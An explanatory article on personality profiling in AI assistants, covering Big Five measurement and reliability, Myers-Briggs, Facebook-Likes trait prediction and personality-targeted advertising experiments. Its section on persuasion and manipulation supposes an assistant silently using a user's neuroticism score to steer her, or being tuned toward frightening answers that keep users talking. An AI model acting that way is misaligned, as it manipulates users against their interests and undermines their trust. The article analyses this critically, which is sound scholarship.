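# Personality Profiling in AI Assistants and the Risk of Manipulation

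## Traits, profiles, tailoring and manipulation

Personality profiling in AI assistants means using information about a person's lasting psychological tendencies to shape what a chatbot tells them. It is a form of personalization, which *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines as a process by which an AI system adapts its behavior to what it knows or can infer about an individual user. The system may get personality information from a questionnaire or estimate it from what the user has written. Advertisers tried fitting messages to personality well before chatbots could hold a conversation. An assistant differs from an advertisement because people bring it their own questions, often private ones, and act on the answers.

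Suppose an accountant with four months of savings and no other offer asks an assistant whether to quit her job. The assistant's instructions include a note that she is high in neuroticism, meaning prone to anxiety and low mood. The assistant might acknowledge that the decision is stressful, work through a budget for the months without pay, and advise her to stay until she has signed a new contract. If the note had described her as low in neuroticism, the assistant might have skipped the reassurance, planned a fast job search, and told her to give notice on Friday.

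The accountant's two answers differ in tone. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) describes a professor who gets two emails from the same student, one panicking and one confident. A skilled professor gives the same information both times, but reassures the student first when answering the panicking email and goes straight to the question when answering the confident one. The accountant's answers also differ in content, since one contains a budget and the other a search plan. Even if every sentence in both is true, the two answers will leave her with different pictures of her situation.

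*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use Big Five traits to predict what a user wants. In one example, a traveler high in neuroticism should get a three-hour layover, for peace of mind, and a traveler low in it should get a 45-minute one. The rule that anxious people want safety came from the researchers' reading of psychological theory, and the preferences in the dataset are synthetic, though real travelers may well choose the same way. Fifteen human annotators, given questions matched to their own dominant traits, approved of the expected answer 91% of the time, which is some support from a small group. A model that does well on the test can apply the rule, but the rule may not suit the accountant. If her job is what makes her anxious, her anxiety may be a reason to leave it.

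In psychology, a trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in certain ways, which people have to different degrees. The standard model is the Big Five: openness (curiosity, originality), conscientiousness (planning, self-control), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness), agreeableness (cooperation, a wish for harmony) and neuroticism. *Individual differences in emotional reactivity*, a 2026 review, ranks the Big Five among the most influential and best supported models in the field. Everyone has a score on all five traits, so "neurotic" describes a position on a scale, not a type of person. Some questionnaires avoid the word. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page calls neuroticism "negative emotionality" and divides the five traits into 15 narrower ones.

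### Correlation and effect size

A correlation (r) measures how closely two quantities go together, from −1 through 0 to 1. Judge, Heller and Mount (2002), in *Five-factor model of personality and job satisfaction*, pooled 163 samples and estimated r = −.29 between neuroticism and job satisfaction. Bruk-Lee and Khoury (2009), in *Replicating and Extending Past Personality/Job Satisfaction Meta-Analyses*, got −.25 from 187 studies. People higher in neuroticism therefore tend to like their jobs less, but with many exceptions. If both quantities follow a bell curve, r = −.29 means that about 41 of every 100 people in the more neurotic half of a workforce are also in the more satisfied half.

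Researchers often square the correlation and call the result "variance explained". Here r squared is .084, so neuroticism explains about 8% of the variance in job satisfaction, which sounds negligible. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, think squaring is misleading, and they borrow a coin game to show why. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and receives the value of each coin that lands heads. The dime's correlation with the payoff is .89, twice the nickel's .45, just as the dime is worth twice as much. Squaring the correlations gives 80% and 20%, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much.

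Experiments usually compare groups, and a common measure of the difference is Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). Suppose readers of a tailored message rate a training course 4.3 on a seven-point scale, readers of a generic message rate it 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d is 0.2, which corresponds to an r of about .10 if the groups are of equal size. If each message goes to 100 readers and half of the 200 sign up for the course, an r of .10 means that 55 readers of the tailored message sign up, compared with 45 readers of the generic one.

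For comparison, Funder and Ozer put the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose at r = .11. They put the average published effect in social psychology at .21, which is probably too high because journals favor significant results. They consider an effect of .10 small for a single event but potentially consequential over many events. Someone who consults an assistant every day has many such events, but the effects accumulate only if the answers keep influencing the person in the same direction.

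### How a profile reaches the assistant

A profile is a stored or implicit description of a user that an assistant conditions its answers on. The most direct way to supply one is to write it into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the user's question. *Words or Deeds?* (2026), a study of how well models predict people's decisions in games played with an AI agent, did this using only numbers. The added text said that the player had completed a Big Five questionnaire and listed the five scores on a scale from 1 to 5, each next to the average for the 42 players (2.95 for neuroticism, 3.76 for agreeableness). A model needs these averages to tell whether a score such as 3.4 is high for this group.

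Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 992 people who sought relationship advice from a model over five days. Participants first filled in a long survey. For one group, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each person's answers as a short character sketch, in which a score of 4 out of 5 might become "often stays on task". The researchers then put the sketch in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. A sketch is easier to use than a row of scores, but it can leave out how the person compares with others.

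A second group in the same study had a profile made of notes from earlier chats. At the end of each day, the researchers generated a summary of everything the person had discussed so far and added it to the prompt for the next session. Commercial assistants also keep saved memories. Such notes need not mention a trait, but a model can still infer a good deal about the accountant from a note like "Has drafted three resignation letters and sent none."

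A profile can also form within a single conversation, without being saved. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five fairly small open models pairs of matched dialogues that ended in the same request for five movies. The dialogues in a pair differed only in whether the user's turns contained cues to race, gender or age, such as foods, hobbies and cultural references. No user stated an identity. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues suggesting a White user shifted them in none. Yan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, with and without the cues. In the strongest case, the size of the difference in activations correlated at .87 with the size of the shift in recommendations, and removing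 the difference during generation often suppressed the shift. The study tested only demographic cues, so it doesn't show whether anxious phrasing changes career advice in the same way. If it does, the accountant could be profiled without filling in a questionnaire, and would have no saved note to delete.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Personality vs. Personalization in AI Systems* adds further training of the model itself as another method. It distinguishes all of this from the assistant's own personality, meaning its voice and character. For example, an assistant can be cheerful with all its users without knowing anything about them.

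### From a trait to someone's goal

A personality profile can have the effect its critics fear, or its promoters hope for, only if five conditions hold. The system must measure a trait, store it, and tailor an answer to it. The answer must then change what the user believes or does, and the change must serve someone's goal.

Measurement can fail because a mood looks like a trait. Harry and colleagues scored 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, three each from different forums, and found that about 74% of the variation in psychological scores was within the same person from post to post, while 26% was between people. The 74% probably overstates the role of mood, because the calculation counts measurement error as within-person variation, and the two scoring methods barely agreed on any single trait (the average correlation was .06). Harry and colleagues reply that the split is steady across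 26 scales and that the scores behave sensibly, with neuroticism higher on a forum about suicide. Either way, one panicky message at midnight is weak evidence about the accountant's personality, but an inference drawn from it can remain stored after the mood has passed.

Predictions become weaker still when the trait itself is inferred. Neuroticism correlates −.29 with job satisfaction. Suppose an inferred neuroticism score correlates .30 with the real trait, a hypothetical but not unreasonable figure. If the score carries no other information about how she feels at work, its correlation with her job satisfaction is .30 × −.29, or about −.09, and it would be simpler to ask her whether she likes the job.

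An assistant may not tailor its replies to a user's profile even when it has one. When Harry and colleagues described six psychological profiles to GPT-4o and two smaller models, all now old, the replies changed when any profile was present but hardly differed from one profile to the next. Tailored replies may also have little effect of their own. In DeepMind's five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues attributed several of the changes in how people related to the assistant mainly to repeated use, not to personalization, although the personalized groups did differ in their attitudes and behavior around seeking advice and sharing information.

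The remaining factor is the goal of the tailoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers build personalization mainly because users want it, while recognizing that it can also lengthen sessions and lead a larger share of users to buy. The accountant wants to make a good decision about her job, but a company that earns more when she keeps chatting or clicks on a recruiter's offer may have a different goal.

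### Persuasion and manipulation

Changing someone's mind isn't manipulation in itself. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as giving reasons that a person can reflect on and evaluate. Coercion takes away the acceptable alternatives, and its victim usually knows it. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about how to make that definition more precise, and laws set their own definitions. The disagreement matters most when an answer is tailored to a trait and is also true and helpful. The advice to the anxious accountant to stay until she has an offer is such a case, if we assume it is good advice.

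Defining manipulation as bypassing reason altogether, as hypnosis and subliminal advertising supposedly do, is too narrow. It excludes the accountant's case, because she reads the answer and thinks it over, but it also excludes guilt trips and gaslighting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Counting any non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, because that includes graphic warnings about smoking, dressing up for an interview, and presumably a kind opening sentence. Robert Noggle proposed a more usable test in 1996. He holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards proper to them, for instance by producing fear out of proportion to the danger. By this test, reassurance that brings the accountant's worry down to the size of the risk is not manipulative, but an accurate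 list of everything that could go wrong is manipulative if it is arranged to push her worry well above the risk.

In Joel Rudinow's 1978 account, a manipulator uses deception or plays on a "supposed weakness" of the target. Because the weakness need only be supposed, targeting one the user doesn't have is still attempted manipulation, so an inaccurate profile is no defense. A true statement can also be manipulative. A warning about savings is manipulation if the system chose it because an anxious reader is likely to give in to it, but not if the system chose it because it bears on the decision. Readers can't tell from the text alone why the system chose it.

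Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They imagine a martini lover who agrees that she shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Her friends know she worries about her weight, so they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. Although the articles were accurate and she endorsed the outcome, Susser and colleagues say her friends manipulated her, because she took their plan for her own decision. An assistant that silently uses the accountant's neuroticism score to steer her is in much the same position, even if its advice is sound. Telling her about the score and how it shaped the answer would largely remove the objection.

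Disclosing an influence doesn't always stop it from being manipulative, since people call nagging and peer pressure manipulative even though both are visible. In *(Online) manipulation*, Michael Klenk concludes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the influencer uses whatever works and disregards whether it shows the target a reason. This account fits software better than older ones, most of which depend on someone's intention. Developers can be careless in this sense without intending to frighten the accountant. If they train an assistant toward whatever keeps users talking, and a frightening answer does that, they are careless even when the answer is true.

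A developer might object that this sort of influence is unavoidable, because an assistant has to answer in some tone and put some fact first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the same defense of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, with the analogy of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crowding to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

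## The Big Five and Myers-Briggs questionnaires

Most Big Five scores come from self-report inventories, questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves. Psychologists judge an inventory partly by its reliability, meaning how consistent the results are when people retake it and how consistent their answers are across related items. They also judge its validity, meaning how well a score reflects the trait and supports the way it is used. The note calling the accountant "high in neuroticism" could come from a very reliable questionnaire and still be a poor guide to the advice she needs.

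### How an inventory works

Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, describe how they built a 60-item questionnaire and print every item. They began with the inventory's 15 narrower traits, or facets, three for each of the Big Five. The facets of neuroticism, for instance, are anxiety, depression and emotional volatility. For each facet they chose one to three adjectives as markers, then searched through 885 adjectives and 2,552 short phrases on which a panel of adults in Oregon had rated themselves. They wanted wording that correlated with its own marker and with little else. "Act as a leader", for example, correlated .36 with "assertive" and only .26 with "outgoing", so they combined it with another promising word to make the assertiveness item "Is dominant, acts as a leader".

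This work, together with items from an older version, gave Soto and John 110 candidate items. A thousand visitors to a personality website rated themselves on all 110, and the two psychologists kept four items per facet. Items chosen because they did well in one sample usually look slightly better there than they really are, so Soto and John ran their main tests on new samples of 1,000 website visitors and 470 students.

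Respondents rate each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The anxiety items are "Can be tense", "Worries a lot", "Is relaxed, handles stress well" and "Rarely feels anxious or afraid". Agreeing with either of the last two indicates less anxiety, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6. If the accountant answers 4, 5, 2 and 2, the last two become 4 and 4, and her anxiety score is the average, 4.25. Her neuroticism score is the average of these four items and the eight on depression and volatility. Half the items on every scale are reversed because some people agree with almost anything. Someone who answers 5 to all four anxiety items gets 5, 5, 1 and 1, which averages 3, the middle of the scale.

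A neuroticism score of 3.5 can belong to someone who worries but has an even temper, or to someone who never worries but flies into rages. An assistant that receives only the five broad scores can't tell which one it is advising. Soto and John describe a trade-off in which a broad score predicts many things moderately well, while a narrow one predicts closely matched things more accurately.

### Reliability, and what ten items lose

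The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which rises toward 1 as the items on a scale correlate more strongly with one another. In the new samples, the five main BFI-2 scales had alphas between .83 and .90, and the four-item facet scales had alphas between .66 and .85. A scale can also have a high alpha because its items are redundant. For example, a scale made up of "Worries a lot" and eleven paraphrases of it would have a very high alpha but would measure little besides worrying.

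Retesting is a more direct check. When 110 of the students took the BFI-2 again eight weeks later, the correlation between their two sets of scores ranged from .76 to .84 across the traits and averaged .80. That is slightly better than usual, though the sample is small. *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment*, a meta-analysis of 848 retest correlations from many questionnaires, reports averages from .69 for agreeableness to .76 for extraversion.

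If the trait does not change over the eight weeks and the errors on the two occasions are independent, a single score correlates with the true trait at the square root of the retest correlation, which is about .9 for a retest correlation of .80. The first assumption is fairly safe. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019), a researcher's blog post, cites an estimate that traits such as neuroticism correlate .98 from one year to the next after correction for unreliability. Compounded over ten years, that gives .82, although few of the studies behind the estimate lasted that long.

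Few people would answer 60 items before asking a chatbot about their job. *Measuring personality in one minute or less* (Rammstedt and John, 2007) shortened the older Big Five Inventory to ten items, two per trait. In GESIS's *BFI-10 English Items*, the two for neuroticism are "is relaxed, handles stress well" and "gets nervous easily". Neither concerns sadness or mood swings, so a calm but deeply gloomy person would get a low score. Two items also allow only nine possible scores per trait, compared with 49 for the BFI-2's twelve.

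Shorter scales are also usually less reliable. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, a scale with reliability R that is cut to a fraction k of its length has reliability kR / (1 − (1 − k)R). A twelve-item scale with a reliability of .87 would drop to about .53 if it kept two average items. Well-chosen items can do better. *Are small measures big problems?*, a meta-analysis of business research, found that brief Big Five measures had much the same internal consistency as long ones, but with some discrepancies in how well they predicted outcomes. High internal consistency doesn't show that a scale covers the whole trait, since answers to two items about nerves may correlate perfectly even if the items miss the rest of neuroticism.

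Short forms can also be unreliable. In *Network Analysis of Physical Activity, Personality, Goal Orientation and Depressive Subdimensions*, a study of college students, a 15-item version of the BFI-2 had alphas from .49 to .66, and the researchers treated their personality results as exploratory only. On the Colby College page for the BFI-2, its developers recommend the full form for most studies.

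### Friends' ratings and life outcomes

Reliability can't show that a questionnaire measures personality, because a person may hold the same mistaken view of herself two months later. Soto and John therefore had 184 students rated by someone who knew them well, usually a friend or romantic partner. The correlation between the students' own scores and the other person's ratings of the same trait averaged .56 and ranged from .42 to .69 across traits. Correlations between different traits averaged only .11, so the two raters agreed about specific traits and not just about whether the student was a nice person.

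Big Five scores also predict how people's lives go. In a replication project published in 2019, Christopher Soto retested 78 previously reported links between the Big Five and outcomes such as marital stability and success at work. About 87% of the attempts gave a significant result in the expected direction, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals. Soto calls these results grounds for "cautious optimism" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Most Links Between Personality Traits and Life Outcomes Are Replicable, Study Shows*.

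One reason for the caution is that all the new data came from self-report surveys of online panels at a single point in time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes*, effects tended to be larger where the original study had also measured the outcome by self-report. People who see everything negatively will report both more anxiety and worse jobs, so the two answers will correlate even if their jobs are fine.

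Soto (2020) adds that a result can replicate without holding for different populations or methods. Beck and Jackson (2021) tested this in *A Mega-Analysis of Personality Prediction*, with 171,395 people from ten long-running panel studies. They related 14 personality characteristics to 14 later outcomes, using statistical matching to compare otherwise similar people. The characteristics still predicted the outcomes, with few differences between groups of people or studies.

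A robust link can still be weak. *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes* reports that conscientiousness has an average correlation of .074 with educational attainment and .069 with pay. All five traits together correlated .232 with educational attainment, and the article rates the Big Five as weaker predictors than cognitive measures. Funder and Ozer argue that small correlations can add up over many people or many events, but the accountant is making a single decision about whether to quit a job.

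### Objections to self-report

People can lie on a questionnaire, and some flatter themselves without meaning to. An applicant for a sales job, for example, has a reason to deny being "sometimes shy". The usual defense is that trait scores are for comparing people, and the comparison still holds if everyone adds half a point to their score. Comparisons become less accurate when some people flatter themselves more than others, but if many answers were skewed this way, BFI-2 scores probably wouldn't agree with friends' ratings as well as they do.

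Someone setting up her own assistant has less to gain from lying than a job applicant. She may still distort her answers if she knows what the assistant will do with them. An anxious user who is tired of being soothed might deny that she worries. This would make her score inaccurate, but it might also get her the brisker replies she wants.

Honest people can also be mistaken about themselves. If a student's self-rating and her friend's rating of her, which correlate at .56, reflect the same trait equally well and err independently, then each correlates with the trait at the square root of .56, or about .75. That is well below the .9 that retesting suggested. Retesting detects random error but can miss a lasting blind spot that a second observer might notice.

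The .75 may understate how well the questionnaires measure neuroticism, however, because friends don't see everything. Simine Vazire found in 2010 that people judged their own inward traits, such as anxiety, more accurately than their friends did, while friends were more accurate on traits that are flattering to have, such as intelligence. No method can bypass both kinds of judgment and measure the trait itself. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) concede in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* that this makes any validation circular to some extent.

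Another difficulty is that items like "Worries a lot" give no comparison group. An accountant with meticulous colleagues may rate herself as careless even though most people would find her very orderly. Concrete items help a little, and people in the same country probably make roughly similar comparisons.

The same problem arises in interpreting a score. Soto and John's website visitors were somewhat higher in neuroticism than their students, so a score between the two averages would be above average for a student and below average for a visitor. A company that wants to call its users "high" or "low" should compare them with figures from a representative sample, which the Colby College page provides for American adults.

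### Outside rich Western countries

Most people in these validation samples were American. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, found that the older Big Five Inventory's five-factor structure had generally held up in a study covering 56 nations. Items on openness fitted less well among participants from South and Southeast Asia and from Africa. In a comparison of 31 countries, items related to their traits in the same way in every country, except for the items on neuroticism. A half-point gap in neuroticism may therefore mean different things in different countries, which is a problem for an assistant that uses one threshold worldwide.

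Some of the low reliability figures may reflect scoring errors. In *Bridging eastern and western personality frameworks*, the Chinese BFI-2 had an alpha of only .36 for openness and .44 for agreeableness. The paper reports reversing 24 items before adding up the scores, but the English scoring key has 30 reversed items. Unless the Chinese key differs, six items may have counted in the wrong direction, which would lower alpha even if the translation were good. *Clustering Analysis of Emotional Expression, Personality Traits, and Psychological Symptoms* also used the Chinese version and reported alphas from .60 to .82. It cites an earlier validation in four Chinese samples with alphas from .74 to .87.

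Other translations have done reasonably well. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports alphas of about .80 or higher for most of the main scales and retest correlations from .72 to .90, though the facets for trust and intellectual curiosity fell below .60. In *Psychometric properties of the Brazilian version of the Big Five Inventory*, only agreeableness fell below the usual standard of .70. It also did so in the German, Danish and Italian versions, so the weakness has little to do with whether a country is outside the rich West. The translations are good enough for much research, but a developer should check the scales again in each country before using them to tailor advice.

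### Myers-Briggs types

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, the best-known personality questionnaire, sorts people into 16 types. Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers based it on the psychiatrist Carl Jung's theory. The questionnaire's four scales run from extraversion to introversion, sensing to intuition, thinking to feeling, and judging to perceiving. The scorer converts the continuous score on each scale into one of two letters, and the four letters make up the type, such as ISTJ.

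The scores behind the Myers-Briggs letters are fairly ordinary trait measures. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa showed in 1989 that these scores track four of the Big Five traits, all except neuroticism. An assistant that knew only the accountant's Myers-Briggs type would therefore learn almost nothing about her tendency to worry.

Splitting scores into two categories loses information. A person just on the introverted side of the cutoff gets the same letter as someone extremely introverted, but a different letter from someone with nearly the same score on the other side. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is at the average, every correlation with an outcome shrinks by about a fifth, so a correlation of .29 becomes .23.

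The cut also makes results unstable. The psychologist David Pittenger reported in a 1993 review of the research that as many as half of the people who retake the questionnaire after five weeks get a different type. Its publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, and the associated Myers & Briggs Foundation reply that people who change usually change one letter, on a scale where their first score was near the middle. The foundation says that 75% to 90% of people keep at least three of their four letters. The publisher also treats the reported type as a starting point for a conversation with a trained practitioner, in which people decide which type fits them best.

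Both sets of figures can be right. If two quantities jointly follow bell curves with correlation r, the share of people who fall on the same side of the average on both is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The formula comes from geometry. Picture the population as a round cloud of points, and the two quantities as two directions across it, separated by the angle whose cosine is r. The people on whom the two quantities disagree fill two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. When r is 0 the directions are at right angles and the wedges take up half the cloud. When r is 1 they disappear.

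Suppose each Myers-Briggs scale has a retest correlation of .80, like the BFI-2, and the four scales are independent and split into letters at the average. A person who retakes the test then has about an 80% chance of keeping any one letter and a 40% chance of keeping all four. About 60% of people would change type, but 81% would keep at least three letters. Reasonably reliable scores could therefore produce both the type changes that critics complain about and the stability that the foundation cites in reply. Reporting the four scores instead of the letters would remove most of the problem. An assistant with "ISTJ" in its prompt doesn't have those scores, and there is usually no practitioner to correct it.

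### What a noisy score does to a tailored answer

An assistant makes the same kind of cut when it treats the accountant as either "high" or "low" in neuroticism. If r is now the correlation between the score and the true trait, the formula gives the share of people the assistant will put on the correct side of the average. That share is about 86% with r = .9, the retest-based figure for the BFI-2, and about 57% with r = .22, compared with 50% for random guessing.

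The .22 figure is realistic for at least one way of guessing traits from text. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), a small, now outdated model read roughly a thousand words of an interview, and its guesses had correlations of at most about .22 with BFI-10 scores, which are not the true traits. Matšenas and colleagues' study of 33 people used guided chats designed to bring out personality and found higher correlations, from .38 to .58, with a 50-item questionnaire.

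Errors are most common near the average, where they matter least. But a weak score also misclassifies many people who are clearly above or below average. The table includes someone whose true neuroticism is one standard deviation above average, higher than that of about 84% of people.

| Correlation of score with trait | Everyone: on the correct side | One SD above average: wrongly placed below | Tailoring effect of 0.20 becomes |
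|---|---|---|---|
| .90 (BFI-2, random error only) | 86% | 2% | 0.18 |
| .75 (BFI-2, judged by agreement with friends) | 77% | 13% | 0.15 |
| .22 (inferred from an interview) | 57% | 41% | 0.04 |

The last column shows how the benefit of tailoring shrinks when the assistant has only a person's score, not their true level of the trait. Suppose a reassuring opening works better than a brisk one for anxious people, and its advantage grows by 0.20 standard deviations for each standard deviation of true neuroticism. People who score one standard deviation above average are, on average, only r standard deviations above it on the trait, because some of them got high scores by luck. The advantage therefore grows by 0.20 × r standard deviations for each standard deviation of the score. More generally, an effect of b per standard deviation of the trait becomes br per standard deviation of the score.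 This assumes that the errors in the score are unrelated to how people respond to reassurance.

An experiment would need about 17 times as many participants to detect a trait's effect if the scores correlate with the trait at r = .22 rather than r = .9, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. A study that tailors messages to inaccurate scores and finds nothing may therefore have missed a real effect of the trait. A manipulator also gains little by using a score that barely correlates with anxiety to target anxious people with a frightening message, though the message may still frighten those who read it.

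### Asking the user instead

Even a perfectly accurate neuroticism score might not help the assistant choose between a reassuring answer and a brisk one. The studies of life outcomes show that traits predict how people feel and what they do, but the assistant needs to know which answer would lead the accountant to a better decision. If reassurance helps people with low scores as much as people with high scores, her score is irrelevant to the choice, however well it predicts her mood.

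A simple alternative to using a trait score is to ask the user, "Shall we start with the risks or with a plan?" The trade-off that Soto and John describe implies that a narrow measure should predict a closely matched outcome better than a broad one would, and few measures are narrower than a question about the answer the user is about to get. The user's reply also reflects how she feels that day.

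Her reply is a self-report too, and people sometimes ask for what they enjoy instead of what helps them. An anxious person might choose reassurance every evening and never decide about the job. A trait score could be more useful then, and it would spare her a question at the start of every conversation. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to receive answers based on their trait scores, their replies to a direct question, or a stranger's profile, and checking months later how their decisions turned out. If the trait scores did better than the stranger's profile but no better than the direct question, an assistant would have no good reason to keep a record of the accountant's neuroticism.

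## Facebook Likes, Cambridge Analytica and personality-targeted advertising

Advertisers can't ask millions of people to fill in a questionnaire before showing them an advertisement, so personality-targeted advertising became practical only when psychologists learned to estimate traits from what people did online. Most of the early work used Facebook, whose users click "Like" on the pages of bands, films, brands and pastimes. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how accurate the estimates are and whether an advertisement written for a trait sells more than an ordinary one.

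### From Likes to trait scores

The data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that ran from 2007 to 2012. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues explain that its users took established psychological tests, including a Big Five questionnaire of up to 100 items, and got their results immediately. The app also encouraged users to share their Facebook profiles. Its creators collected Likes and questionnaire scores from millions of people this way.

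Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from more than 58,000 volunteers to predict traits from Likes alone. The data can be represented as a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,000 Likes, with a 1 where the user clicked and a 0 otherwise. Singular value decomposition finds Likes that tend to occur together. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, it condensed the 55,000 columns into 100 components. Fans of two different metal bands might then score high on the same component even if they shared no Likes. A regression found the weights that best converted the 100 component scores into a questionnaire score, and the researchers could use those weights to estimate the traits of someone who had never seen the questionnaire.

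*Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that the estimates correlated with Big Five questionnaire scores at between .29 and .43. By the formula in the previous section, a model this accurate puts 59% to 64% of people on the correct side of the average. The Facebook Likes paper became famous for much higher figures, such as 85% for telling Democrats from Republicans. Those figures are for an easier task, in which the model receives one person from each group and has to tell which is which.

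In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell reported that personality predictions based on Facebook Likes correlated .56 with people's own questionnaire scores, while ratings by their Facebook friends correlated .49. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* notes that they used LASSO, a form of regression that discards most of the predictors, and ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the sample into ten parts, fits the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, so that the model is always tested on people it wasn't trained on. Accuracy rose with the number of Likes, from ten to beat a work colleague to about 300 to beat a spouse.

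The test gave the model an advantage over the friends. Each friend answered only ten questions, and the study measured accuracy by agreement with the person's own answers, which the model had been fitted to predict. If a man rates himself as easygoing and everyone who knows him disagrees, his friends' ratings count as inaccurate even if they are right.

Later reviews found correlations lower than .56. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits*, found average correlations from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of Facebook studies, found an average of .34 and concluded that such predictions aren't good enough for assessing individuals. An advertiser can tolerate more error than a psychologist because showing someone the wrong advertisement costs a fraction of a penny.

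### Advertisements written for a trait

Early experiments on trait matching (wording a message to fit its recipient's traits) used questionnaires and small samples. Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012), in *Personalized Persuasion*, wrote five advertisements for the same mobile phone, one aimed at each of the Big Five traits. Their 324 survey respondents rated an advertisement more highly the better it fitted their traits. But rating an advertisement does not commit anyone to buying the product, and people often praise advertisements for things they would never buy.

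Matz and colleagues wanted to measure behavior. Facebook let advertisers select people by their Likes, but not by personality. The researchers used the myPersonality data to calculate the average extraversion of the people who had each Like, then picked the Likes with the highest and lowest averages. "Making People Laugh" and the band Slightly Stoopid indicated extraversion, while "Computers" and the television series *Stargate* indicated introversion. They left out Likes if the people who had them were also far from average on any of the other four traits.

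In the first experiment, designers made five lively and five quiet advertisements for a British beauty retailer. Matz and colleagues showed both kinds to extraverted and introverted audiences, all women aged 18 to 40. The second experiment did the same for a crossword app, with openness in place of extraversion. The third had only one audience, players of similar games, who were slightly introverted on average. It compared a puzzle game's standard text, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with a gentler version that read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

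Matz and colleagues' results are widely quoted as "up to 40% more clicks" and "up to 50% more purchases". The table gives the underlying rates, calculated from the counts they published.

| Outcome, per 100,000 people reached | Matched advertisement | Comparison advertisement | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer: clicks | 330 | 331 (mismatched) | none |
| Beauty retailer: purchases | 15 | 10 (mismatched) | 54% more |
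| Crossword app: clicks | 1,523 | 1,109 (mismatched) | 37% more |
| Crossword app: installs | 661 | 507 (mismatched) | 30% more |
| Puzzle game: clicks | 734 | 563 (standard) | 30% more |
| Puzzle game: installs | 374 | 324 (standard) | 15% more |

The 54% difference amounts to about five extra purchases per 100,000 women reached, or one for every 19,000. The correlation between seeing a matched advertisement and buying something was about .002. This understates the effect because so few people buy anything after seeing an advertisement. Even if every buyer had seen a matched one, the correlation would have been only about .011. The retailer would care more about cost. It paid about £8 in advertising per purchase with matched advertisements and about £13 with mismatched ones, so matching was well worth doing if the effect is real.

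The crossword result came almost entirely from people low in openness, who installed the app more than twice as often after seeing the advertisement written for them as after seeing the other one (0.96% against 0.41%). People high in openness installed it slightly less often after seeing theirs, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Matching may work for some people and not others, or the advertisement for people low in openness may simply have been better, and people high in openness didn't mind that it was traditional.

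### Who saw which advertisement

Facebook's delivery system chose which members of each audience saw which advertisement, whereas an ordinary experiment would assign them at random. Such systems predict who will respond to an advertisement and show it to those people, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people within it. Suppose an audience contains students and well-paid professionals. If the quiet advertisement goes mostly to the professionals and the lively one mostly to the students, the quiet one will sell more eyeshadow even if the wording of the advertisements has no effect.

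Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, argued that the experiments therefore couldn't establish that matching caused the purchases. The problem extends beyond personality research. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) describes a study that demonstrated it with simulations and a real campaign. It advises advertisers that they can keep using platform tests to predict which ad will do best on the same platform, but shouldn't treat the difference in results as the effect of the ad itself. A cosmetics company can accept that limitation, but researchers who want to know whether personality targeting changes people's behavior need to isolate the ad's effect.

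Matz and colleagues answered in *Reply to Eckles et al* that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies in general but were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The first experiment gives them some support. Introverts bought more after the quiet advertisement and extraverts bought more after the lively one, and this pattern held after controlling for age. If the system had merely found better customers for the quiet advertisement, that advertisement should have sold more to both audiences. But a system that optimizes each advertisement separately might still find its best customers in the matching audience, and it can use far more information than age to do so.

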